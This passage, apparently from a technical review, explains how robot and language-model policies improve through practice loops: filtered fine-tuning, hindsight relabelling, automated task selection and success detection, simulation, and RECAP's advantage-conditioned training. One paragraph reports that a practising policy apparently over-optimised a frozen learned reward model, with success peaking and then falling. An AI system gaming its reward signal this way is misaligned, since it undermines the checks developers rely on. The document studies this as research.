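Filtered fine-tuning looks like ordinary imitation, but Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it pursues the goal of reinforcement learning indirectly. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J(\theta)$ of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the policy that collected the data produces a particular attempt $\tau$, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the new policy does. The new policy's expected reward is then an average over the old attempts, weighted by the ratio of the two:

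$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_0}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}R(\tau)\right]$$

For any positive number $x$, $x\ge 1+\log x$. Applying this to the ratio gives a lower bound:

$$J(\theta)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_0}\big[R(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]+C$$

$C$ does not depend on the new policy. If the reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures contribute nothing to the formula, and maximising it is the same as behaviour cloning on the successes. Filtered fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on expected reward.

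Filtered fine-tuning is weak because the bound loosens as the new policy moves away from the old one. If the new policy is five times as likely to produce a certain successful attempt, that attempt's weight is 5 in the true objective but only $1+\log 5$, or about 2.6, in the bound, so the method undervalues large changes. It also has no examples of what to avoid. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that this keeps the policy close to its data and limits progress until it collects more. In the mug example, 100 attempts would be enough to show that the handle grip is much better. A method that estimated each grip's value could switch to it at once and reach 80%, whereas one round of filtered fine-tuning reaches 62%.

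Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out how large the improvement is. For a task with a single decision,

$$\frac{V_1-V_0}{V_0}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V_0^{2}}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$ is the variance of the success rates of the policy's actions, weighted by how often it chooses each one. For the mug, this is 0.06/0.25, or a relative gain of 24%, which takes success from 50% to 62%. When a policy's options all work about equally well, it gains almost nothing. Russo's example is a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that starts by choosing them equally often improves from 50% to 50.005%.

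Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence on variance in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They analysed image generators that retrain on pictures users have picked from several candidates. The guaranteed improvement is proportional to the variance in quality. With only one candidate there is no selection, so the guaranteed improvement falls to zero and the original objection is correct.

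Russo also proved that the exact form of this update never lowers the success rate, assuming correct success labels and a perfect fit to the successful attempts. Getting close to this guarantee is harder on a robot than in text, because some attempts succeed partly by luck, such as when a mug happens to slide towards the gripper. Copying the actions doesn't reproduce the luck, so the next policy will meet situations that were rare in the successful recordings, where its training is less reliable. A language model doesn't have this problem while it writes, because adding the same word to the same text always gives the same result.

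Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues tested simulated policies that started with success rates of 30–65% and practised for 10 to 20 rounds of 200 attempts. Filtered fine-tuning usually helped at first, but its gains then levelled off, while policies that used a critic to choose among several possible actions tended to reach much higher success rates. The team also trained a real arm to hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting with five demonstrations. After three rounds of 30 attempts, filtered fine-tuning brought no improvement, while the critic-based method improved the success rate by 30%. The researchers suggest that the first policy had already learned everything the five demonstrations contained. If its successes looked much like its other attempts, filtering would have had little effect. This was a single task with few attempts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

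### What a failure can teach

Filtered fine-tuning discards failures, while RoboCat's hindsight goals turned them into successes at something else.

Suppose all 50 failures in the first round of the mug example ended with the mug on its side. Of these, 42 came from the rim grip and eight from the handle grip. Relabelling turns them into 50 successful examples of tipping a mug over, 84% of them with the rim grip. A policy that takes a goal image as input will learn to grip the rim when the image shows a mug on its side. The new information is where the mug ended up, and nobody has to judge whether the attempt succeeded.

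Relabelling helps less with the original task because, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, it never shows the policy that its actions were wrong for that task. The 18 successful rim grips still reinforce that grip, and the lifting data doesn't show that another 42 failed. The failures may still teach the policy how to bring the gripper to the mug, which can improve lifting as well because one network handles every goal.

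### How the loop differs from related methods

In expert relabelling, best known from DAgger, the policy acts and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached. In the robot loop, most of the recorded actions are the policy's own. *Physical AI* counts training on action labels as supervised learning even when the policy collected the data. The borderline case is an attempt in which an operator takes over halfway, because the policy acts in the first half and an expert then responds to the situation it created.

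Fully online reinforcement learning updates the policy while it practises, whereas the robot loop keeps the policy frozen until a batch is complete. The difference is one of degree. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), the policy makes a fixed number of attempts at each training task, updates, and starts again. This procedure is close to online learning when there is one task and one attempt per update, and becomes learning from a fixed dataset when there is a single very large batch. Russo proved that if a policy trained by filtered fine-tuning collected fresh attempts after every small training step, its updates would point in the same direction as those of REINFORCE, a basic online algorithm.

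Distillation trains one model to copy another. RoboCat's last step is a form of distillation because the new generalist copies its specialists, but plain distillation has no practice step and stops after the copying. RLDG, which *Physical AI* describes, is a borderline case. It trains a specialist for each task by reinforcement learning, then fine-tunes a generalist on the specialists' rollouts. Running it once is distillation from improved teachers. It would become a loop if the new generalist were then the starting point for the next specialists.

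In all these methods, people still determine the training procedure. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise how they train.

### Self-training in language models

The robot loop most closely resembles expert iteration in language models, in which a model generates many answers and trains on the good ones. STaR (2022) fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the correct answer. ReST (2023) also alternates between generating, filtering and training, and Qin and Springenberg interpret it as repeatedly maximising the lower bound described above. These methods are simple, but *Agent Q* (2024) reports that they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text tasks, especially reasoning.

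STaR's outside information comes from known correct answers. Comparing an answer with a key takes little compute, and a program can restart the same problem thousands of times. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that checking is expensive, noisy and slow for robots. The review concludes that the quality of checking limits how far any such loop can improve. Among methods of checking, it ranks running a program or checking a proof highest, learned judges lower, and a model's own internal signals lowest.

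Language models can nevertheless improve for a while without outside answers, because they are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that this gap largely determines how much a model can gain from checking its own work. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls the process "sharpening", in which training makes the model more likely to produce answers it already rates highly. This is consistent with the information limit, since a model can make better use of what it contains without learning anything new about the task.

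The gains may not last. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of a method in which a language model writes mathematics problems and treats its most common answer to each as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. Robot practice is partly protected from this decline, as long as its success labels still reflect what physically happened.

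*CUA-Master* (2026), a method for training models to operate a computer, falls between the language-model and robot loops. The model acts in real software, and the developers keep only the attempts that pass a check. Each round adds the new attempts to the old ones and retrains from the same original model to avoid drift. A final stage applies reinforcement learning. As with a robot, the model's actions change an environment outside it, and the results determine what it learns. The difference is that a program can usually restore the software to its starting state and check the result automatically.

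## Collecting and judging attempts without a person at every robot

If a person has to choose each task for a robot, put the objects back and record whether the attempt worked, practice takes about as much labour as demonstrations. RoboCat's developers automated much of this work in one laboratory, but they needed hundreds of demonstrations and a separate success detector for every task. Later teams have used general vision-language models for parts of this work.

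### Choosing what to practise

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) let a language model set the tasks for a fleet of mobile robots in four office buildings. Each robot drives to a spot near some objects, where a vision-language model describes the scene. A language model then lists possible tasks, following a written "robot constitution" that rules out, among other things, tasks that involve sharp objects or need two arms. Given a second prompt, the language model filters the list and assigns each remaining task to RT-2 (an early VLA), a hand-written grasping program or a person operating the robot remotely. The robot attempts one of the tasks and starts again.

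Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. One person could supervise three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones.

The language model's proposals were feasible 83% of the time, compared with 52% for a program that paired verbs and objects at random. In a sample of 259 proposals, 31 were unsafe or impossible. The filter caught 17 of these but also rejected 28 acceptable proposals. Human operators turned down the 14 bad proposals that the filter missed, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that some supervision remains necessary.

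| Control of the robot | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

AutoRT was closer to a data-collection project than to a self-improvement loop, because a learned policy made only about 1% of the attempts and produced roughly 44 successes. Fine-tuning an older policy, RT-1, on the data improved it slightly, from 0 to 3 successes in 24 attempts at picking objects up from unfamiliar heights and from 1 to 3 in 10 attempts at wiping. The data contained only about 12 attempts per instruction, and Ahn and colleagues note that data spread so thinly are hard to learn from.

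In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) went on to retrain the policy that had practised. Their system, SOAR, ran on five robot arms at the University of California, Berkeley, in ten tabletop scenes that differed from the policy's training data. Their vision-language model was not good enough to invent tasks freely, because it might suggest opening a microwave that the arm could not reach. People therefore wrote a list of tasks that the robots could physically do. The model picked the tasks that were possible in the current scene, and the software chose the one that the robots had tried least.

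SOAR's policy takes a goal image, as RoboCat's does, but nobody has to photograph the goal. An image-editing model generates it from the current camera view and the instruction, showing how the scene should look a little later. The policy moves towards each generated image for 20 steps, with five images per attempt. The vision-language model then judges from the last camera image whether the attempt succeeded. The policy trains on the attempts judged successful, using images the robot actually reached as hindsight goals.

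Hindsight goals limit the damage from a wrong verdict. Suppose the robot fails to open a drawer but the model marks the attempt as a success. A policy trained on written instructions would learn that these movements are how to "open the drawer". SOAR's policy would learn only, and correctly, that they lead to the scene in the last image.

After about 120 robot-hours of practice, the average success rate rose from 28% to 57% when each scene had its own policy. Zhou and colleagues also trained one policy on the practice data from all ten scenes. On six tasks, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the single-scene policies and 33% before practice. A policy that took written instructions directly improved from 0% to 32% with data from one scene, but only to 28% with data from all ten. The published rates for single tasks are all multiples of 10%, so each is probably based on about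 ten attempts.

Choosing the least-tried task spreads practice evenly, even over tasks the robot has already mastered. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, direct it towards weaknesses instead. Their system, FIND, controls one arm with eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. The starting policy is π0.5, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. A vision-language model determines which of the eight tasks are possible, and the software draws one at random with probability

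$$P(\tau_i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task $i$, and the sum covers only the tasks that are possible now. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps mastered tasks in rotation, so the system can detect if they get worse. Suppose the robot can either take a cube out of a bowl, with a recent success rate of 90%, or open a drawer, with a rate of 40%. The weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises the drawer six times out of seven.

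Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, with people judging 20 attempts per task. Without the preference for weak tasks, the success rate rose much more slowly. FIND does not invent tasks, despite the paper's title, and it relies on a policy that already succeeds at each task some of the time. A task that always failed would receive the largest possible weight and waste practice time.

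### Preparing the scene for the next attempt

One way to avoid manual resets is to teach the robot to undo its own work. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) introduced MEDAL++, in which a robot starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and practises both doing a task and undoing it. It also infers the reward from the demonstrations, so nobody has to score the attempts. On real robots, this practice improved the success rate by 30–70% over behaviour cloning on the demonstrations alone.

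Fang and colleagues object that a robot able to restore any scene would already have many of the skills it is supposed to be learning. Putting scattered objects back can be harder than the original task. FIND therefore starts each attempt from whatever the last one left behind and never tries to restore a particular arrangement. RoboCat's policy pools and SOAR also start each attempt where the last one ended.

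This reduces the need for a person without removing it. In one six-hour run, FIND's arm made 456 attempts, and somebody had to rearrange the scene 30 times:

- An object had landed in an awkward position 21 times.
- Objects had ended up in positions where they were hard to separate seven times.
- An object had left the robot's reach twice.

That is one interruption every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without one was 48 minutes. At the same rate, a person looking after ten such robots would have to step in every 72 seconds. Most interruptions followed failures that left objects in positions the training data hardly covered, so a better policy should lead to fewer interruptions.

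Simple equipment can also help. Zhou and colleagues put plexiglass barriers around their tables to stop objects from falling off overnight. AutoRT's mobile robots could drive to another scene, although a supervisor occasionally tidied up after them.

Chaining tasks works only if each task ends in a state where another can begin. Fang and colleagues therefore chose pairs of tasks that undo each other, and they acknowledge that the method may not extend to other tasks. A robot learning to crack eggs, for example, would need a new egg for every attempt.

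### Predicting the steps left until success

The success detectors described so far give one verdict at the end of an attempt. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), working at Google DeepMind, trained a model to estimate progress throughout. They finished the work in April 2024, using PaLI, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, as the starting point. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations with two objectives, behaviour cloning and predicting how many time steps remained until the recording reached its goal. Labels for the second objective come automatically from the recordings, since an image taken 40 steps before the end is labelled 40.

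Let $d(o_t,g)$ be the model's average prediction for observation $o_t$ and goal $g$. The reward for each step is the amount by which the prediction falls:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

If the robot moves towards an apple and the prediction drops from 40 steps to 38, the reward is 2. If the apple then slips and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is −22. Once the prediction falls below a small threshold, the system ends the attempt and counts it as a success.

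The predictions can reflect fine details. In a simulated task, one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. The predicted time rose when the robot dropped the peg, and stayed high after it picked the peg up at an angle that made insertion impossible. In another attempt, the socket began to slip from the gripper. The slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views, but the model's prediction immediately widened to cover both a quick recovery and several slower ones.

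For the practice stage, the team made two copies of the fine-tuned model. One acts as the policy and keeps learning, while the other stays frozen and provides the rewards. The robots collect a batch of attempts, training updates the policy 16 times, and the software discards the batch and starts another. Each update makes an action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

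With $\gamma=0.9$, progress made ten steps later counts for about a third as much as immediate progress.

This reward is closely related to the value function. If each step costs 1, then $-d$ is the value of the current situation for the people who recorded the demonstrations, written $V^\mu$. For an attempt that ends in success, the sum becomes

$$R_t=(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,V^\mu(o_{i+1},g)-V^\mu(o_t,g)$$

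The first term favours routes through situations from which the demonstrators would have finished soon. The second corrects for how close the robot already was to the goal. The policy can therefore become faster than the demonstrators, while training steers it towards situations they handled well. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated dot and demonstrations that pass through five unnecessary waypoints. The policy learned the detours through behaviour cloning, but practice quickly removed most of them.

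The main experiments compared letting the robots practise with collecting more demonstrations. The robots pushed coloured blocks around a board, following instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". The percentages in brackets are the amounts of data relative to the full set of demonstrations.

| Setting | Few demonstrations | Many demonstrations | Few demonstrations plus practice |
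|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 45% (10%) | 60% (80%) | 75% (10% + 1%) |
| Real robots | 62–63% (20%) | 62–63% (80%) | 87–88% (20% + 3%) |

On the real robots, quadrupling the number of demonstrations made almost no difference, while about 20 hours of practice on three or four robots added 25 percentage points. One person looked after all the robots, replacing blocks that fell off the table and reshuffling any board that had gone several minutes without a reset, but did not label any attempts. Recording demonstrations by remote control would have taken one operator per robot.

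Pushing blocks is an easy case, because the arm moves in only two dimensions and every block stays in view. In the peg-and-socket task, 5,000 demonstrations plus 2,500 practice attempts gave better results than 10,000 demonstrations alone, and nearly matched the results from 15,000. But the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the simulator added a bonus for true success. The demonstrations came from a small policy trained on 800 human ones, so the comparison does not directly measure how much human labour practice saves.

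The team then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which was in neither the policy's robot data nor the reward model's. The starting policy had already practised with blocks, so this tested whether skills and rewards carry over to a new object. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised success from 63% to 85%. A banana tends to spin when pushed, and the policy learned to push it at the middle or the tips.

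General pretraining was important for the rewards. With a reward model of the same architecture but no pretraining, practice brought little improvement with the two smaller sets of demonstrations. The reward model can still fail in situations that the demonstrations do not cover, such as an accident from which no operator had to recover.

### How detector errors reach the training data

Suppose a policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. Its detector accepts a fraction $c$ of the successes and, by mistake, a fraction $f$ of the failures. The share of failures among the accepted attempts is

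$$\frac{f(1-p)}{cp+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, 100 attempts contain 20 successes and 80 failures. The detector accepts 19 of the successes and 8 of the failures, so about 30% of the accepted attempts are failures, even though it judges 91% of all attempts correctly.

| True success rate | Attempts accepted | Failures among those accepted |
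|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 67% |
| 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 53% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 2.6% |

The data therefore contain the most errors at the start of a new task, when the policy is weak. RT-2's success rate in AutoRT was 4.7%, close to the rate in the first row. If practice improves the policy despite these errors, later batches will contain fewer of them.

Accepting failures harms the collected data much more than rejecting successes. For the policy that succeeds 20% of the time, catching every success would only reduce the share of failures among accepted attempts from 30% to 29%. Reducing that share to 5% would require a detector that accepts just one failure in 80. Developers can therefore use a strict detector even if it discards some good attempts. If the detector uses predicted steps, they can make it stricter by lowering the threshold.

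The detector's errors also make progress look smaller than it is. If the true success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the share of accepted attempts rises from 27% to 78%. Developers can correct for this if they have measured both error rates.

Published measurements are limited, apart from the figure of about 90% for RoboCat's detectors. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues call their step-based detector very robust, and more reliable than a model trained directly to answer yes or no, but they give no error rates. Fang and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on 100 pairs of images from before and after an attempt, and each model was right on 95–100% of them. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no mistakes and took an average of 2.6 seconds per verdict. A perfect score on 100 pairs is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The test also combined successes and failures in one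 accuracy figure, but the formula needs a separate error rate for each.

A final image of an open drawer does not show whether the robot opened it or found it open, so using two images removes one source of error. FIND's judgments were also fairly reliable during practice. At the end of training, the model's judgments gave a success rate of 70.4%, compared with 71.9% when people judged separate attempts. In FIND, judging a failed attempt a success would reward the wrong actions and also lower the task's priority in future practice.

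The formula assumes that the error rates stay fixed as the policy changes. But training could push the policy towards behaviour that the detector wrongly accepts, which would raise $f$. In the closest case among these experiments, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could peak and then fall if practice continued. They suspect that the policy was over-optimising the predicted reward, but they did not identify the cause or show which mistakes it might have exploited. They suggest better rules for when to stop. They also froze the reward model, which prevents the kind of drift that Li and colleagues saw when a language model was retrained on its own verdicts. But a frozen model repeats the same mistakes in every batch, so people still need to check some of the attempts.

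### Practising in simulation or on real robots

Simulation needs neither manual resets nor a camera-based detector, because the simulator sets and can read the position of every object. Eric Jang gave further reasons to use simulation in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021): results are easier to reproduce, mistakes during learning are less dangerous, and nobody has to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

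The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder thinks simulation will win. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, compares robot policies with early chatbots, which learned by imitation and were often unreliable. Reinforcement learning fixed much of this for language models, and Vedder expects it to do the same for robots. Having people correct a robot on every new task would take too much work. Vedder therefore proposes copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, practising there and moving the policy back to a real robot. (Practice inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what would happen next, is another option.)

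Torne, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning with Super-Linear Scaling*, built a system of this kind, called CASHER. Volunteers scan their kitchens with a phone, which takes under five minutes, and software turns the scans into simulated scenes. The system then works through the scenes in batches:

1. For the first batch, people give ten demonstrations per scene by steering a simulated robot with a keyboard.
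2. Reinforcement learning improves on these demonstrations. This stage uses the exact positions of objects, which makes learning faster.
3. A generalist that sees only camera-based observations learns to copy the results.
4. In the next batch, the generalist attempts the tasks itself, and its successes replace human demonstrations. People help only in scenes where reinforcement learning still fails.

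The number of human demonstrations fell with each batch. The final policy outperformed one trained with human demonstrations for every scene, possibly because the generalist's own attempts were more consistent than people's. In a separate test with human demonstrations throughout, a policy trained on 56 scanned scenes succeeded 62% of the time at putting bowls, cups and mugs into sinks in real kitchens it had not trained on. Across eight more kitchens, success rose from 16% with nine training scenes to 60% with 56.

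Scanning can also help a policy adapt to a particular kitchen. Torne and colleagues chose two scenes where a policy succeeded at most 20% of the time, scanned them and let the policy practise in simulation. Success improved by 55% on average without any new demonstrations. This saved human labour but needed a lot of computing, which still took longer than collecting demonstrations on real robots would have. The comparisons did not include practice on real robots.

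The main objection to simulation is the sim-to-real gap. *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes from Stanford, defines it as the mismatch between two functions:

$$x^{\text{sim}}_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(x_t,u_t,e),\qquad x^{\text{real}}_{t+1}=f_{\text{real}}(x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current state, $u_t$ is the robot's command and $e$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as mass. The same command in the same state can lead to different results if these settings differ. A policy may learn a grip that works only because the simulated mug has slightly too much friction. Torne and colleagues add that simulators cannot yet accurately reproduce some things, including liquids and objects that change shape.

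The size of the gap depends on the task. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to a real machine without changes, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Torne and colleagues tested policies for placing dishes in sinks and found that those with higher success rates in simulation also did better in real kitchens. Simulation can therefore help compare policies even when its success rates are not exact.

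In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer, and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so agents have to keep learning from their own experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". They are discussing AI agents in general, but their argument applies well to robots in homes and shops, where objects and layouts keep changing. Real practice also avoids the work of building a simulated copy, although it brings back the problems of resets and detector errors.

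So far, the evidence favours simulation for rigid objects in scenes that are easy to scan, and practice on real robots where contact is hard to model or a few hours of practice are enough. The two can also be combined. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a policy on real block-pushing demonstrations, then tested it in a simulated version of the task. It succeeded 22% of the time. An amount of practice equal to 3% of the demonstration data raised this to 59%, about as good as training on 80% of the simulated demonstrations. They expect a short period of practice to also help policies move from simulation to real robots, but they did not test this.

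## Training a stronger specialist by reinforcement learning

Filtered fine-tuning trains only on successful attempts, so it discards a lot of correct work on long tasks. Suppose folding a box takes five stages, each stage succeeds 80% of the time, and an attempt ends at the first mistake. Out of 100 attempts, about 33 will succeed, and they will contain about 164 correctly completed stages. The 67 failures will contain about 105 more, so filtering discards 39% of the correctly completed stages.

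Successful attempts also contain mistakes. A robot that fumbles a cardboard flap three times before folding it has still made a box, so the next policy, trained on that attempt, learns to fumble too. Amin and colleagues allow ten minutes for their box task, or 30,000 commands at 50 a second. One success label for the whole attempt doesn't show which commands helped.

Reinforcement learning can supply this missing information by estimating how good each action was. Amin and colleagues use it to train the whole VLA. RLDG and PLD instead use it to train a much smaller network for each task, then fine-tune the VLA on that network's attempts.

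### RECAP's reward and value function

Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a policy trained with RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), on 17 November 2025. RECAP labels recorded actions as better or worse than usual and trains the policy on all of them together with their labels. When the policy runs on the robot, its input includes the label for better actions.

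RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every step until the task is done and a large penalty for failure. This requires only a success-or-failure label for each attempt, so the same reward works for coffee, laundry and box tasks. In a successful attempt, the return from any step is minus the number of steps left.

A separate network learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It starts from a vision-language model with 670 million parameters. Since some tasks take much longer than others, Amin and colleagues divide each return by the task's maximum length, which puts all values between −1 and 0. They then split this range into 201 bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. Its training objective is

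$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\in D}\Big[\sum_{o_t\in\tau}H\big(R^{B}_t(\tau),\,p_\phi(V\mid o_t,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where $R^B_t(\tau)$ is the bin that contains the actual return from time $t$, and $p_\phi$ is the network's prediction. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the network gave the correct bin a high probability. The value is the average over all bins, weighted by their probabilities.

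Suppose a robot has 200 seconds to make an espresso and has a loose grip on the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. The network might predict a 70% chance of finishing in another 40 seconds, which has a value of −0.2, and a 30% chance of failing, which has a value near −1. The average value is about −0.44. A firmer grip would lower the predicted chance of failure and raise the average.

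During fine-tuning, RECAP calculates the advantage by looking 50 steps (one second) ahead. If a sleeve slips during that second and the predicted time left rises from 60 seconds to 63 instead of falling to 59, the robot has lost four seconds.

The network scores situations rather than individual actions, so an action gets credit for whatever happened in the following second, including luck. The scores also depend on the mix of people and earlier policies that produced the recordings. Amin and colleagues acknowledge a critic could in principle do better, but found this simpler network highly reliable.

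### The "Advantage: positive" input

RECAP reduces each advantage $A$ to a yes-or-no label by comparing it with a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ for the task:

$$I_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A(o_t,a_t,\ell)>\epsilon_\ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", after the instruction. During training the label matches the recorded action. On the robot, the software always supplies "Advantage: positive".

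The team set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive in pretraining, and usually about 40% of the practice data in each later round. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team lowered this share to about 10%, because the policy trained on demonstrations was already reliable but slow. The team reset the threshold each round, so the share stayed about the same even as the policy improved.

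The training objective combines two forms of behaviour cloning:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell)\big]$$

One term trains the policy without the label, the other trains it with the label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In practice, the team leaves the label out 30% of the time instead of choosing a value for $\alpha$.

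The earlier mug example shows why this can work faster than filtering. The policy starts by choosing the handle grip, which is better than the rim grip, only 40% of the time. If the values are exact and the threshold is zero, every handle grip gets a positive label, even in the eight attempts that failed, and every rim grip gets a negative one. A policy that receives "Advantage: positive" will then always choose the handle and succeed 80% of the time, compared with 62% after one round of filtered fine-tuning.

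Real labels contain errors. If the value function mislabels one grip in five, 73% of the positive examples will be handle grips, and success will rise to 66%. The policy can sharpen its choice further by comparing what it would do with and without the label:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

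Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the behaviour in the recordings and $I$ stands for a positive label. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives the ordinary policy with the positive label. With $\beta=2$, the share of handle grips in the example rises from 73% to 91%, and success reaches 76%. Amin and colleagues use $\beta=1$ by default and sometimes values between 1.5 and 2.5, because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

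In theory, the improved policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the recordings. Like Russo's guarantee for filtered fine-tuning, this assumes exact estimates and a perfect fit. The method can only favour actions that already appear in the data, which is also the main limit of filtered fine-tuning. Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy". New solutions have to come from randomness in the policy or from people.

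### The full procedure

Algorithm 1 in *π*0.6* proceeds as follows:

1. Train a value function on demonstrations of many tasks.
2. Label the same demonstrations with it and pretrain the policy on them.
3. Fine-tune the value function and the policy on demonstrations of the target task.
4. Let the policy practise the task and add its attempts to the task's data.
5. Fine-tune the value function on all of the task's data.
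6. Update the labels and fine-tune the policy on the same data.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 as often as needed.

The pretraining data consist of tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. In step 3, the team gives every demonstrated action a positive label, which worked slightly better than using the value function's labels. In every round, steps 5 and 6 start from the pretrained networks rather than the previous round's networks.

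In some practice attempts, an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. RECAP labels every correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always act well. Corrections can teach the policy to recover from serious mistakes, but they are unlikely to improve finer qualities such as speed, because taking over interrupts the robot and even experts do not correct it consistently.

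People also decided which attempts had succeeded and reset the scene afterwards. RECAP therefore automates the learning but, unlike FIND or SOAR, leaves much of the work around each robot to people.

RECAP keeps the failed attempts. The advantage depends on how the situation changed over the next second, so folding a flap well can get a positive label even if the robot later runs out of time. Bad actions stay in the data as negative examples. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes training VLAs further on both successful and failed attempts.

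### What RECAP achieved

For each task, Amin and colleagues started from a policy they had pretrained with RECAP and fine-tuned on demonstrations. The table shows the improvement over that policy.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 autonomous attempts a round, two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Assemble boxes | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 corrected attempts a round, two rounds | Throughput doubled |
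| Fold varied laundry | 500 s | 450 autonomous and 287 corrected attempts | Throughput more than doubled, about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous and 429 corrected attempts, one round | Throughput more than doubled, about half as many failures |

The T-shirt experiment is the clearest evidence that a policy can improve by practice alone, because nobody corrected the robots. Success rose above 90% in the first round, and the second round mainly increased speed. Even if every attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds, the four robots would have needed less than 17 hours in total per round, not counting resets.

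The box task improved less smoothly. Its success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell after the first and reached twice its starting level only after the second. Amin and colleagues say that such a long task needs more data. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts, and most of the failures were due to running out of time.

The experiments on boxes, varied laundry and espresso do not show how much of the improvement came from practice and how much from human corrections. Operators corrected the robot in about half of the espresso attempts, so those attempts contain new human actions as well as the policy's own.

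The final success rate stayed below 90% only on varied laundry. The policy learned to fold 11 types of clothing, but the reported result covers only button-up shirts, one of the hardest. In longer demonstrations, the robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this took no corrections or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous and 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment. It is therefore unclear whether practice alone removed the mistake.

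### Comparison with AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two established ways of using advantages. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is behaviour cloning in which each action's weight grows exponentially with its advantage, so actions with low advantages have almost no influence. AWR is therefore close to filtering individual actions rather than whole attempts.

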